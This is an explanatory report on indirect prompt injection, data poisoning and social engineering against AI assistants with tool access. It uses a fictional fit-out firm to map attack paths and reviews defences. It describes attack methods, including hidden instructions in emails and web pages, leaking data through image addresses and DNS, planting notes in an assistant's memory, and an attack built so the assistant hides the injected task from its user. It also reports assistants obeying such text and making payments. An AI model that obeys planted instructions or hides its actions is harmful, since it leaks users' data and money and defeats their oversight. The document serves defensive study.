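# Data poisoning and social engineering against AI assistants with tool access: attacks and defences

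## How an assistant with tools works, and why outside text can steer it

An AI assistant with tool access combines a language model, which continues a text by predicting what comes next, with software that lets the model read a person's data and act on that person's behalf. Vendors often call such assistants "agents". The assistant takes each action by calling a tool, which is a function for a task such as sending an email, opening a web page or making a payment.

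The access that makes an assistant useful also exposes it to attack. Much of what it reads comes from untrusted sources, which are sources that someone other than the user or the operator (whoever sets the assistant up) can write to. Text from these sources can change what the assistant does next. Attackers either corrupt the information the assistant relies on (data poisoning) or deceive someone about who is asking for what (social engineering). Their goal is often exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

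A fictional firm of 40 people fits out shops and offices. Its AI assistant reads the office manager's mail, searches a shared folder of quotes and contracts, opens web pages, keeps notes, sends email and prepares payments.

### One request, step by step

The office manager asks the assistant to check whether the timber supplier's latest invoice matches the quote the firm accepted and, if it does, to tell the supplier when to expect payment. The software first assembles the context window, the single stretch of text the model reads before each step. The window contains the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any saved notes, the conversation so far and the manager's new request.

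The model then writes the name of a tool and the values to call it with, here a mail search for the supplier's name. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software runs the search and adds the supplier's email to the context window, and the model reads the whole window again. Next it requests a search of the shared folder, and the software adds the quote to the same window. Then it requests an outgoing email, with a recipient and a body, and the software sends it. The loop normally ends when the model writes a plain answer instead of another tool request.

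So the supplier's email, which nobody at the firm wrote, was in the same context window as the manager's request, and the model chose its next step after reading both.

The loop also lets defenders block actions, because the model must request each one in writing before it happens, and software can refuse the request. The firm's own software can't always do this. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers. The model may search and read several times there, and the firm's software can usually check what ran only afterwards.

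The mail search was a simple case of retrieval, which means searching a document collection and placing the best matches in the context window. The manager did not pick the documents and may never see them. Anyone who can add a file to the collection, or get a web page to rank well, may get text into that window. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, warned that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and that attackers could use ordinary search engine optimisation to raise a planted page in the results.

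Memory consists of notes that the assistant's software saves in one session and makes available to the model in later ones. According to *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT store a user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit rules, such as always replying formally. Stored rules are the most sensitive of these because in later sessions they look like something the user once asked for.

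The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The application the user works in acts as the host, which manages connections, permissions and consent. Each outside service runs a server, which declares what it offers, including its tools, under the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026). A call contains a tool's name and its arguments, such as "search" and a search term. Since July 2026, there have been no protocol-level sessions, so each request stands alone. If a server must keep information between calls, the Model Context Protocol project suggests that a tool issue an identifier for the model to pass back as an argument. The identifier therefore enters the model's context window, along with tool descriptions that may come from outside the firm.

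### Instructions in the wrong place

Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the firm's other quotes to an outside address. If the model complies, the firm has suffered an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the assistant to act for them by placing an instruction in content it reads during a task.

The direct form, in which the attacker types to the model, became known first. According to Rijo's *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), the security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and the developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. Greshake and colleagues introduced and named the indirect form in February 2023 and showed that it worked on products already in use.

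Their main target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions in the page that a human reader couldn't see steered the chat. In one test, hidden instructions told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and work, and once it had the name, it pressed the user to follow a link containing the name.

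GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was harder to attack. Injections in imported code could work, but they were much less effective in larger projects. The team also built mock assistants. One of these read a hostile email and passed the attack on to contacts in the user's address book. Another saved part of an attack to memory, behaved normally after a reset, and fell under the attacker's control again when the user asked it to read its notes. Because these demonstrations used mock assistants and prepared content, they don't show how often such attacks would succeed. They do show that an attacker can succeed without access to the victim's account or machine, by writing text somewhere the assistant will read it.

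### Why there is no dependable boundary

Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which has a known fix. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a program pastes what a visitor types into a web form directly into such a command, the visitor can type SQL into the name field and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as part of the command.

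In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes the recruiter's words and the candidate's words in the same way, because it has no separate input for the CV.

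In security, a "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable" one. Blocking known attack phrases does little, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Revising the wording in response to how the defended system behaves is called an adaptive attack. The resulting advice is to reduce the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it can do, and to keep language models out of any job where the remaining risk is too high.

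This argument is based on how present models work and is not a proof. David C writes that there is a "good chance" injection will never be fully mitigated. People with quite different interests agree. OpenAI, which sells assistants, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, made the same diagnosis six months later, according to Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

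Developers wrap each part of the context window in tags that mark it as system instructions, user message or tool output, and they train models to give the tags different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models go by these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected that activity.

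They then put users' words from real conversations inside tool tags. Text that sounded like a user still registered as user text. Across four models, the classifier gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 percent and the tool role no more than 20 percent. If the models went by the tags, it should have classified the words as tool output.

This also affected the models' behaviour. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to send out a private file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal (it can also mean the share of test scenarios), was 2 percent when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent when it registered most as user text. The four models they probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger ones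 may keep better track of who is speaking, and how well current models resist would have to be tested. The result suggests why labelling has disappointed, since the attacker controls the wording, and the wording influenced these models more than the developer's tags did.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that the separators, role labels and written warnings now in use are worth having but "do not create a hard security boundary". Researchers are working on stronger separation, such as regions of the context window that the model could read for information but that could not change its goals or permissions.

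Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt the values in a tool call even when the model follows no outside instructions. If the assistant finds a wrong account number for the timber supplier, it can follow the office manager's instructions exactly and still prepare a payment to a thief.

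### Poisoned data and deceived people

That wrong account number could have got there in two ways. An attacker with access to the shared folder might have edited the supplier's record. This is data poisoning, which means corrupting data that the assistant trains on, looks up, remembers or uses to choose its tools. Or the attacker might have posed as the supplier's accounts department and written to the office manager to announce a change of bank. This is social engineering, which means getting a person, or an assistant acting for one, to do something by deceiving them about who is asking or why. The firm would need a different remedy for each. A poisoned record keeps misdirecting payments until someone finds and corrects it, while the false announcement fails if the manager rings the supplier on a known number.

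Indirect prompt injection can be either data poisoning or social engineering. It is data poisoning when the instruction is in a stored document, and social engineering when the instruction is disguised as a message from the boss to deceive the assistant about who is asking. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes all prompt injection as social engineering, and the company has some evidence for the comparison. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble confidence tricks. One email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, looked like a routine follow-up about staffing and claimed that the assistant already had authority to collect and submit an employee's details. It worked half the time in tests where the user had asked for research across the day's mail.

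A single attack can be both. Microsoft's researchers found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The button deceives visitors about what they are asking for, and the saved note corrupts the assistant's memory. If the firm's office manager clicked such a button on a courier company's blog and asked for courier recommendations weeks later, the assistant could favour that company, with nothing to link its answer to the button.

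Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. It is unclear how many of these attempts succeeded, since the effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred when the researchers tested them. Better labels alone would not solve this problem, because the planted instruction arrives in the user's own message, and a model that followed the labels perfectly would still give it the user's authority.

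Defenders therefore put much of their effort into the system around the model. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 calls for sandboxing (running the assistant in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The defences fall into three families. Scoping limits which data and tools the assistant can use and which values it can give those tools, so the firm's assistant might prepare payments only to accounts already on file. Provenance is a record of where information came from, and the system uses it to decide what that information may influence. In review, a person or an automated classifier checks incoming data or a proposed action, as when the office manager approves a payment before it goes out.

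## Listing what the assistant reads, what it can do and who can write to it

Before the firm decides what to limit, track or check, it has to know where an attack could enter and what it could do. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from older software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A hostile email can do little to an assistant that has no tools, and outsiders can't misdirect a payment tool if nothing they write reaches the model.

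The defender lists every source the assistant reads, marks who can write to each one, and lists every action the assistant can take that has consequences. The defender then pairs each untrusted source with each of those actions, and every pair is a possible attack path.

### What it reads

It is easy to leave something out, so it helps to start from the parts of the system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several national agencies wrote together, names the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For the firm's office assistant, the operator's instructions and the office manager's own requests count as trusted. Five other sources do not:

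- **Outside email.** Anyone who has the firm's address can write to it.
- **Web pages.** The owner of a page controls it, and on many sites so does anyone who can leave a review or a comment.
- **Shared files.** Staff write most of them, but subcontractors upload quotes through a link and staff save email attachments there.
- **Third-party tool descriptions and results.** The firm has connected a courier's tracking service and a supplier's price list. Each company controls what its tool returns, as does anyone who breaks into its server.
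- **Memory.** Outsiders can't open the assistant's notes. The assistant writes those notes after reading outsiders' emails and pages, however, so their words can end up there.

Stored material can do harm only when it gets back into the context window. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes what survives a session from what a later session reads, and notes that software loads some stored material by default and some only after a search or a file request. The map should record which applies to each item, because a false note that loads every morning has far more chances to do damage than a false file that only a rare search would find.

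The assistant reads about 250 outside items a day. If one in 10,000 were hostile, it would meet one roughly every 40 working days.

### What it can do

An action belongs on the map if it sends something out, makes a lasting change or commits the firm to something. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises concentrating on effects the assistant can complete before anyone makes another decision, so the map includes sending an email but not drafting one. The office assistant can take five such actions: email outsiders, open any web address, pay, edit files and write to memory. It proposes about 40 of these actions a day. Currently, a payment it prepares goes out with the day's batch unless somebody stops it.

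The list of what the assistant can do should include opening web addresses, which is easy to overlook because it looks like reading. Requesting a page sends its address to the server that hosts it, and an address can contain text, including a client's name or a confidential price. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can leak data in the same way.

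### The 25 pairs

Five untrusted sources and five consequential actions make 25 pairs. The table gives one harm that an attacker might aim for with each.

| Untrusted source | Email outsiders | Open any web address | Pay | Edit files | Write to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email | Forwards rival quotes to a stranger | Leaks a client's details in an address | Pays a false invoice | Changes a supplier's bank details | Saves a rule to trust the sender |
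| Web pages | Sends an enquiry that reveals prices | Leaks mail to the page's owner | Pays for an unwanted order | Copies false prices into a quote | Records a company as preferred |
| Shared files | Sends a contract to a competitor | Leaks contract terms in an address | Pays an account planted in a file | Overwrites other contracts | Saves false payment terms |
| Tool descriptions and results | Copies mail to the tool's maker | Leaks search terms to a server | Pays an inflated delivery charge | Fills the price list with false figures | Saves a preference for that tool |
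| Memory | Copies an outsider into later emails | Leaks data in each new session | Misdirects later payments | Repeats a false figure in new quotes | Renews a false note |

Every cell in the grid is filled, because all sources feed the same context window. The firm has to start from the full grid, and can then remove pairs by restricting tools and data.

The grid lists files and memory as both sources and actions because some attacks have the assistant change stored data and then act on it later. A false email could lead the assistant to change a supplier's bank details in the shared folder, and two weeks later the assistant could use those details to make a payment. Anyone who checked the payment against the file would find that they matched.

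### Which paths to treat first

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to find paths that can leak data. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues (reports that anyone may file on a software project), read private code, and publish proposed changes that could include the private material.

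The office assistant has the full trifecta. It can read the firm's mail and contracts, so any of the ten pairs in the "email outsiders" and "open any web address" columns could leak them. If subcontractors can read the shared folder as well as add to it, editing a file could also leak them, which raises the number of pairs to 15. According to Willison, when researchers reported such flaws in finished products, the vendors usually moved promptly to block the route by which data could leak. A firm that combines tools from several companies has no vendor to do this for it.

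The trifecta does not cover the false invoice, which costs the firm money without any data leaving. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomed a broader rule that Meta had just published. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an assistant no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
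- it can change state (alter something that lasts, such as a file or a bank balance) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't be split into sessions with fresh context windows, a person has to supervise it or the firm needs another reliable check. Meta adapted the name from a 2019 rule for Google's Chromium browser project. Under that rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

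The office assistant has all three of Meta's properties whenever it handles the mail. To comply, the firm could let it read only messages from known senders, keep it away from private data and payments, or have the manager approve what it sends and changes. Each option has a drawback; the first, for example, would make the assistant miss enquiries from new customers.

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an assistant that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an assistant without such access could change only unimportant things. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but it makes the rule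 depend heavily on what the defender counts as sensitive. The firm would surely count its bank account but might not count the assistant's memory, in which case an assistant researching couriers on the web could save a false note while appearing to comply with the rule.

Limiting the rule to a session makes this worse, because an attacker's instruction can outlast the session once the assistant has saved it in its memory notes. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening or summarising the notes does not reliably remove the instruction. A later session that reads only the assistant's own notes may therefore look free of untrusted input when it isn't.

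A dangerous pair can also look harmless because the assistant seldom takes the action. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested 29 model endpoints (models as their providers serve them) by planting a rule in a document. Most of those that stored the rule in memory also carried it out in a later session. Three leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but the request in those runs was only for a draft, so the assistant hardly ever sent anything. When a follow-up supplied the content and asked the assistant to send it, the same three leaked data in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs.

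### What attackers want

Both rules work best against attackers who want to exfiltrate data or trigger an unauthorised action, such as making a payment or deleting a contract. Attackers may also want to corrupt the assistant's advice, gain lasting influence over the assistant or run up its owner's costs.

Corrupted advice can cause harm even if the assistant takes none of the five actions. For example, a web page can lead the assistant to recommend a poor supplier as the best one, and the manager then places the order. Meta says its rule does not address misinformation in an assistant's answers. The grid has no column for it either, so the firm should separately list the decisions people make based on the assistant's advice.

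Attackers usually want lasting influence over an assistant as a means to another goal. An attacker who changes a note or stored file can wait for a session in which the assistant has something worth taking.

An attacker can run up costs because the provider charges for the whole context window on every model call. If the first window holds P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the software keeps every result, the total input over N calls is N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2. With a first window of 5,000 tokens and tool results of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls use 140,000 input tokens. If an attacker pads each result to 40,000 tokens, the same ten calls use 1.85 million.

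*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind, in which a tool the user had already approved began to return inflated results. Across 243 runs with six model families, the total input in the worst session was 14,293 times the input of its first call. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost only about $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless one. Such costs would matter more to a firm whose assistant runs unattended all day. Where a spending limit exists, the attack can use it up and stop legitimate work. The study assumes that the attacker already controls the tool's results and does not estimate how often that happens.

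### Checking the map against the OWASP list

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a list for agentic applications, its term for assistants that act through tools. The names in the table come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), and the descriptions follow *Agentic Security* (2026), slides that Sotiropoulos presented a month later.

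| OWASP risk | What happens | Place on the firm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text gives the assistant a new objective | Every untrusted source |
| Tool Misuse | The assistant uses permitted tools harmfully | Every action |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | The assistant inherits more access than it should have | The accounts behind the tools |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or compromised | Tool descriptions and results |
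| Unexpected Code Execution | The assistant generates or runs unsafe code | None, as it can't run code |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | False content shapes later work | Memory and shared files |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between assistants | None, as the firm has only one |
| Cascading Failures | One error spreads through linked systems | Paths that cross the grid twice |
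| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful on the assistant's word | The manager's decisions |
| Rogue Agents | The assistant departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Any action, possibly with no attacker |

The entries overlap, since a single hostile email can hijack a goal, misuse a tool and poison memory. They also mix causes with consequences. The list is therefore more useful for checking a map than for replacing one. Here it points to the accounts behind the tools and the manager's own judgement, which are both missing from the grid. Sotiropoulos gives an example of the danger to human judgement, in which a finance employee approves a fraudulent supplier payment after the assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry had influenced that verification.

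OWASP's agentic list has no separate entry for running up costs. Its 2025 list for language-model applications covered this under "Unbounded Consumption". OWASP (2026) says the new edition of that list includes more cross-references to the agentic list, so a defender should consult both.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues named a real incident for six of the ten risks. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2026 survey has since found recorded software flaws, vendor warnings or breach reports for nearly every category. But most of the new attack data comes from programming assistants, so it is a weaker guide to how often an office assistant will have security problems.

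### How a map goes wrong

For each source, the defender should ask who could have supplied the words, tracing them back past the folder where they are stored to the form, attachment or web page they came from. The most common temptation is to mark a source as trusted because the firm owns the place where it is stored. For example, a firm's website may have an enquiry form whose entries go into a spreadsheet in the shared folder. The spreadsheet is an internal file, but any visitor to the website can write in it. If the firm marks shared files as trusted, it removes five pairs from the grid, or ten if it also marks memory as trusted, and leaves those attack paths undefended.

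A map can also become outdated without the firm changing anything. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. If the courier's tracking tool began to accept bookings, the grid would grow to six columns and 30 pairs. OpenAI advises keeping such new actions switched off until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed them, alone and in combination with the tools the assistant already has.

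## Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files

An indirect prompt injection goes through five stages. The attacker places text, the assistant reads it, the model treats it as an instruction, the model requests a tool call, and the call has an effect. The attack fails if any stage fails.

Suppose a stranger emails the fit-out firm to ask what a new café would cost. Below the enquiry, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added an instruction to send the firm's recent quotes to another address.

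### From planted text to harm

Placing the text is usually the easiest part of the attack, and here it takes only the firm's email address. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, planted an instruction in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant read the description and could then show the customer a phishing message. On the web, attackers often put instructions in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and page headers. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found about 70 percent of the injections in their survey in such parts. Defenders can filter mail, restrict who can upload files and strip out invisible text, but stripping doesn't remove a visible instruction on page 30 of a contract.

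The café email is harmless until it enters the assistant's context window. It will get there if the office manager asks for a summary of the day's mail, but probably not if the manager asks about one supplier. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask or write an email that matches many searches. If the assistant sorts mail as it arrives, the attacker doesn't have to do either, because the assistant reads every message. Defenders can narrow the searches and leave out mail from strangers when a task doesn't need it.

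Next, the model has to treat the text as an instruction. Most injections on the web are crude, and 99 percent of those that Khodayari and colleagues found simply tried to replace the model's current task. In the team's 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 percent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure, which gives the model clues about where each piece of text came from. Better-worded injections can succeed far more often, as the fake staffing email did in half of tests. Training and classifiers make compliance less likely but can't rule it out.

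The attack also works only if the assistant has a tool that can do what the attacker wants, and an outsider usually doesn't know which tools it has. An instruction to make a payment fails if the assistant can't make payments. When the assistant tries to use a tool, ordinary software can stop the attack without interpreting the text, for example by refusing to send attachments to any address the firm has never written to.

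Finally, the tool call has to benefit the attacker before anyone intervenes. The firm can't recall an email sent to a stranger, but it can cancel a payment that is still waiting in the day's batch.

The chance that a hostile email causes harm is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. Suppose that half of such emails pass the mail filter, the assistant reads 80 percent of those, the model obeys 5 percent of the ones it reads, and half of the resulting tool calls go through and do damage. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01, so one email in a hundred causes harm. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A model that obeyed a tenth as often would reduce that to about 10 percent. A rule that always blocks the harmful call, regardless of how the email is worded, would reduce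 it to zero for that action.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let a single email leak a company's internal data. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed it in June 2025.

The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work, and retrieval placed the email in the context window along with internal documents. The email instructed Copilot to find the most sensitive information in the context window and include it in the address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the employee's browser automatically requested the image, and the request carried the information out. Anything in Copilot's context window was at risk, which could include other emails, stored files and chat messages.

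Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

Microsoft had protections at several stages, and the attack got past all of them. An injection classifier missed the email, which read like a message to a person. A filter for outside links failed to recognise the link. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that could forward the request to the attacker's server.

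The leak also needed no tool call in the usual sense, because displaying the answer was enough. A firm that checked every email and payment its assistant proposed would still have missed the leak, so the firm's map has to include automatic image loading under "open any web address".

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is an example of what an attacker could have done rather than a known theft.

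The fix closed one route in one product, and researchers have since found similar routes in others. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports zero-click flaws that exposed customer records in Salesforce's assistants. The data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. A lookup sends a name to a server, and the name can contain stolen text. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click leak from Atlassian's assistant that occurred even when an organisation had restricted web search.

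### What attackers have tried

Two large surveys of the public web, both published in April 2026, found many injections but few serious ones. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to filter out the many articles that only discuss injection, and had people check the rest.

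Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the user's files. Google judged that these were mostly experiments by individual site owners and unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

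Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from October 2025, and two smaller databases, and confirmed 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by getting them to produce nonsense. Thousands more were defensive, for example to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted the assistant's own standing instructions.

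In the archive portion, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. If the firm's assistant read 250 random web pages a day, it would meet one about every two working years, and that one would most likely be harmless. The actual rate could be higher because the assistant reads pages it finds by searching, and an attacker can push a page up the results for what it is looking for. Both surveys relied on known phrases, so they would tend to miss an injection written to look like normal business text, which is the kind most likely to work. Neither survey covers private email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

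Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which drew press coverage in July 2026, describes criminals trying to get money by hiding instructions in web pages. One site posed as documentation for programming software. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error and gave instructions for paying by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker also put the demand in the structured data that search engines use to interpret a page. Some assistants may trust this data more than the page's ordinary text. One GitHub account had ten repositories linked to sites of this kind.

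Zscaler, a security company, tested the site on 26 models, giving each a payment tool with no spending limit but no real money. Four made the payment. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text meant to convince assistants that it was genuine. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, two models each accepted the fake in one of the test conditions. This suggests the firm could reduce this risk simply by giving the assistant the known addresses of its bank and suppliers rather than letting it search for them.

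Check Point, another security company, measures what its products detect in its customers' AI traffic. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the detection rate for long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of what it observed, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool results, so Check Point considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection. That is a reasonable guess, but a prompt's length doesn't show where its text came from. The figures are also rates rather than counts of attacks, and a detection doesn't show that an assistant obeyed.

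### What attackers have gained

Confirmed losses are much harder to find than attempts, and some reports do not distinguish between them. The AI-generated summary of OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses. Zscaler's evidence does not show this. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none of the payments matched the small amount the site requested. Zscaler described its results as "measurable real-world impact", although the payments its models made were in a sandbox.

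Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have asked for only $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an assistant's spending limit. If so, a limit on the size of each payment would do little to stop this scam. Banker recommends that a person approve every payment.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to take three billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens, worth about $174,000, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from accounts at the time, since the original post is gone. The attacker reportedly posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and transferred the tokens. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into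 Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr, the service behind the bot, confirmed that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the instruction.

This case only partly fits the definition of indirect injection, because the attacker wrote to Grok openly rather than hiding text in something Grok read for someone else. The second step fits better, since Bankrbot acted on text that originally came from a stranger. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reported that Bankr said most of the funds had been returned, so the lasting loss was smaller than the headline figure.

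Public evidence up to December 2026 shows many attempts, repeated demonstrations on real products and little confirmed harm. This is somewhat reassuring about how common successful attacks are, but victims can't be relied on to notice them. The Grok theft was visible because it happened in public posts and on a public ledger, whereas a firm might never find out that its assistant had forwarded a few quotes.

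### When the assistant goes back to work

In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee tested how often a successful injection leaves no sign in the assistant's answer. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, to make 949 pairs, each combining a user task with an injected task. For example, a user might ask about spending in March while a transaction record contains an instruction to change the user's password.

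The attack success rate is the share of the 949 pairs in which the assistant carried out the injected task. The covert success rate is the share in which it did so without revealing this in its final answer. A language model classified whether each answer revealed the attack, and its classifications agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample.

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of earlier attacks. Whether the user could notice an attack depended largely on what the assistant did last, because its final answer tends to describe its most recent work. The assistant stopped right after the injected task in 71 percent of the successes that the user could have noticed, and it returned to the user's request before finishing in 68 percent of the hidden ones. Lee and colleagues then designed an attack that poses as a follow-up from the user and, once the injected task is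 done, steers the assistant back to the original request.

Two attacks that succeed equally often can differ widely in how often they stay hidden. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new attack and an earlier one that imitated the markers between speakers in a conversation each succeeded in 32 percent of pairs. The new attack stayed hidden in 24 percent, and the earlier one in fewer than 3 percent.

The table shows how the new attack did against five defences. The figures are averages of the results for four models.

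| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Covert success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% | 29% |
| Injection detector | A classifier blocks suspicious tool results | 9% | 6% |
| Warning | The standing instructions forbid obeying tool results | 38% | 21% |
| Delimiters | Marks around each tool result label it as data | 44% | 30% |
| Repeated request | The user's request appears again after each tool result | 28% | 23% |
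| Task Shield | A check blocks tool calls that don't serve the user's task | 10% | 9% |

The detector and Task Shield were the only defences that greatly reduced successful attacks. Delimiters had no effect on average, which fits the earlier finding that wording can outweigh labels. Few attacks succeeded against Task Shield, but nearly nine in ten of those that did were hidden, compared with two in three with no defence. A firm that uses such a check therefore can't rely on the assistant's answers to reveal successful attacks.

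The four models were all at least a year old by August 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current assistants would follow hidden instructions. The office tasks, which most resemble the fit-out firm's work, had lower covert success rates than the other three settings, at 6 to 25 percent without a defence. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because longer tasks give the assistant more chances to skip the injection or mention it. Hidden attacks can go unnoticed even with stronger models, because users usually want an assistant to report only on what they asked for.

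### Signs that remain

The user may notice that the assistant is doing worse work during an attack. Under the new attack, Qwen3-235B completed 35 percent of the users' own tasks, down from 90 percent without an attack. The other three models also did worse. A single failed task is only weak evidence of an attack, however, because assistants fail for many other reasons. Llama 3.3 failed almost half of the tasks without an attack.

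The effects are better evidence. If the assistant sent the café enquirer a set of quotes, the sent folder may contain a message that nobody asked for. The office manager could also find an unexpected item in the payment batch or a changed date on a contract file.

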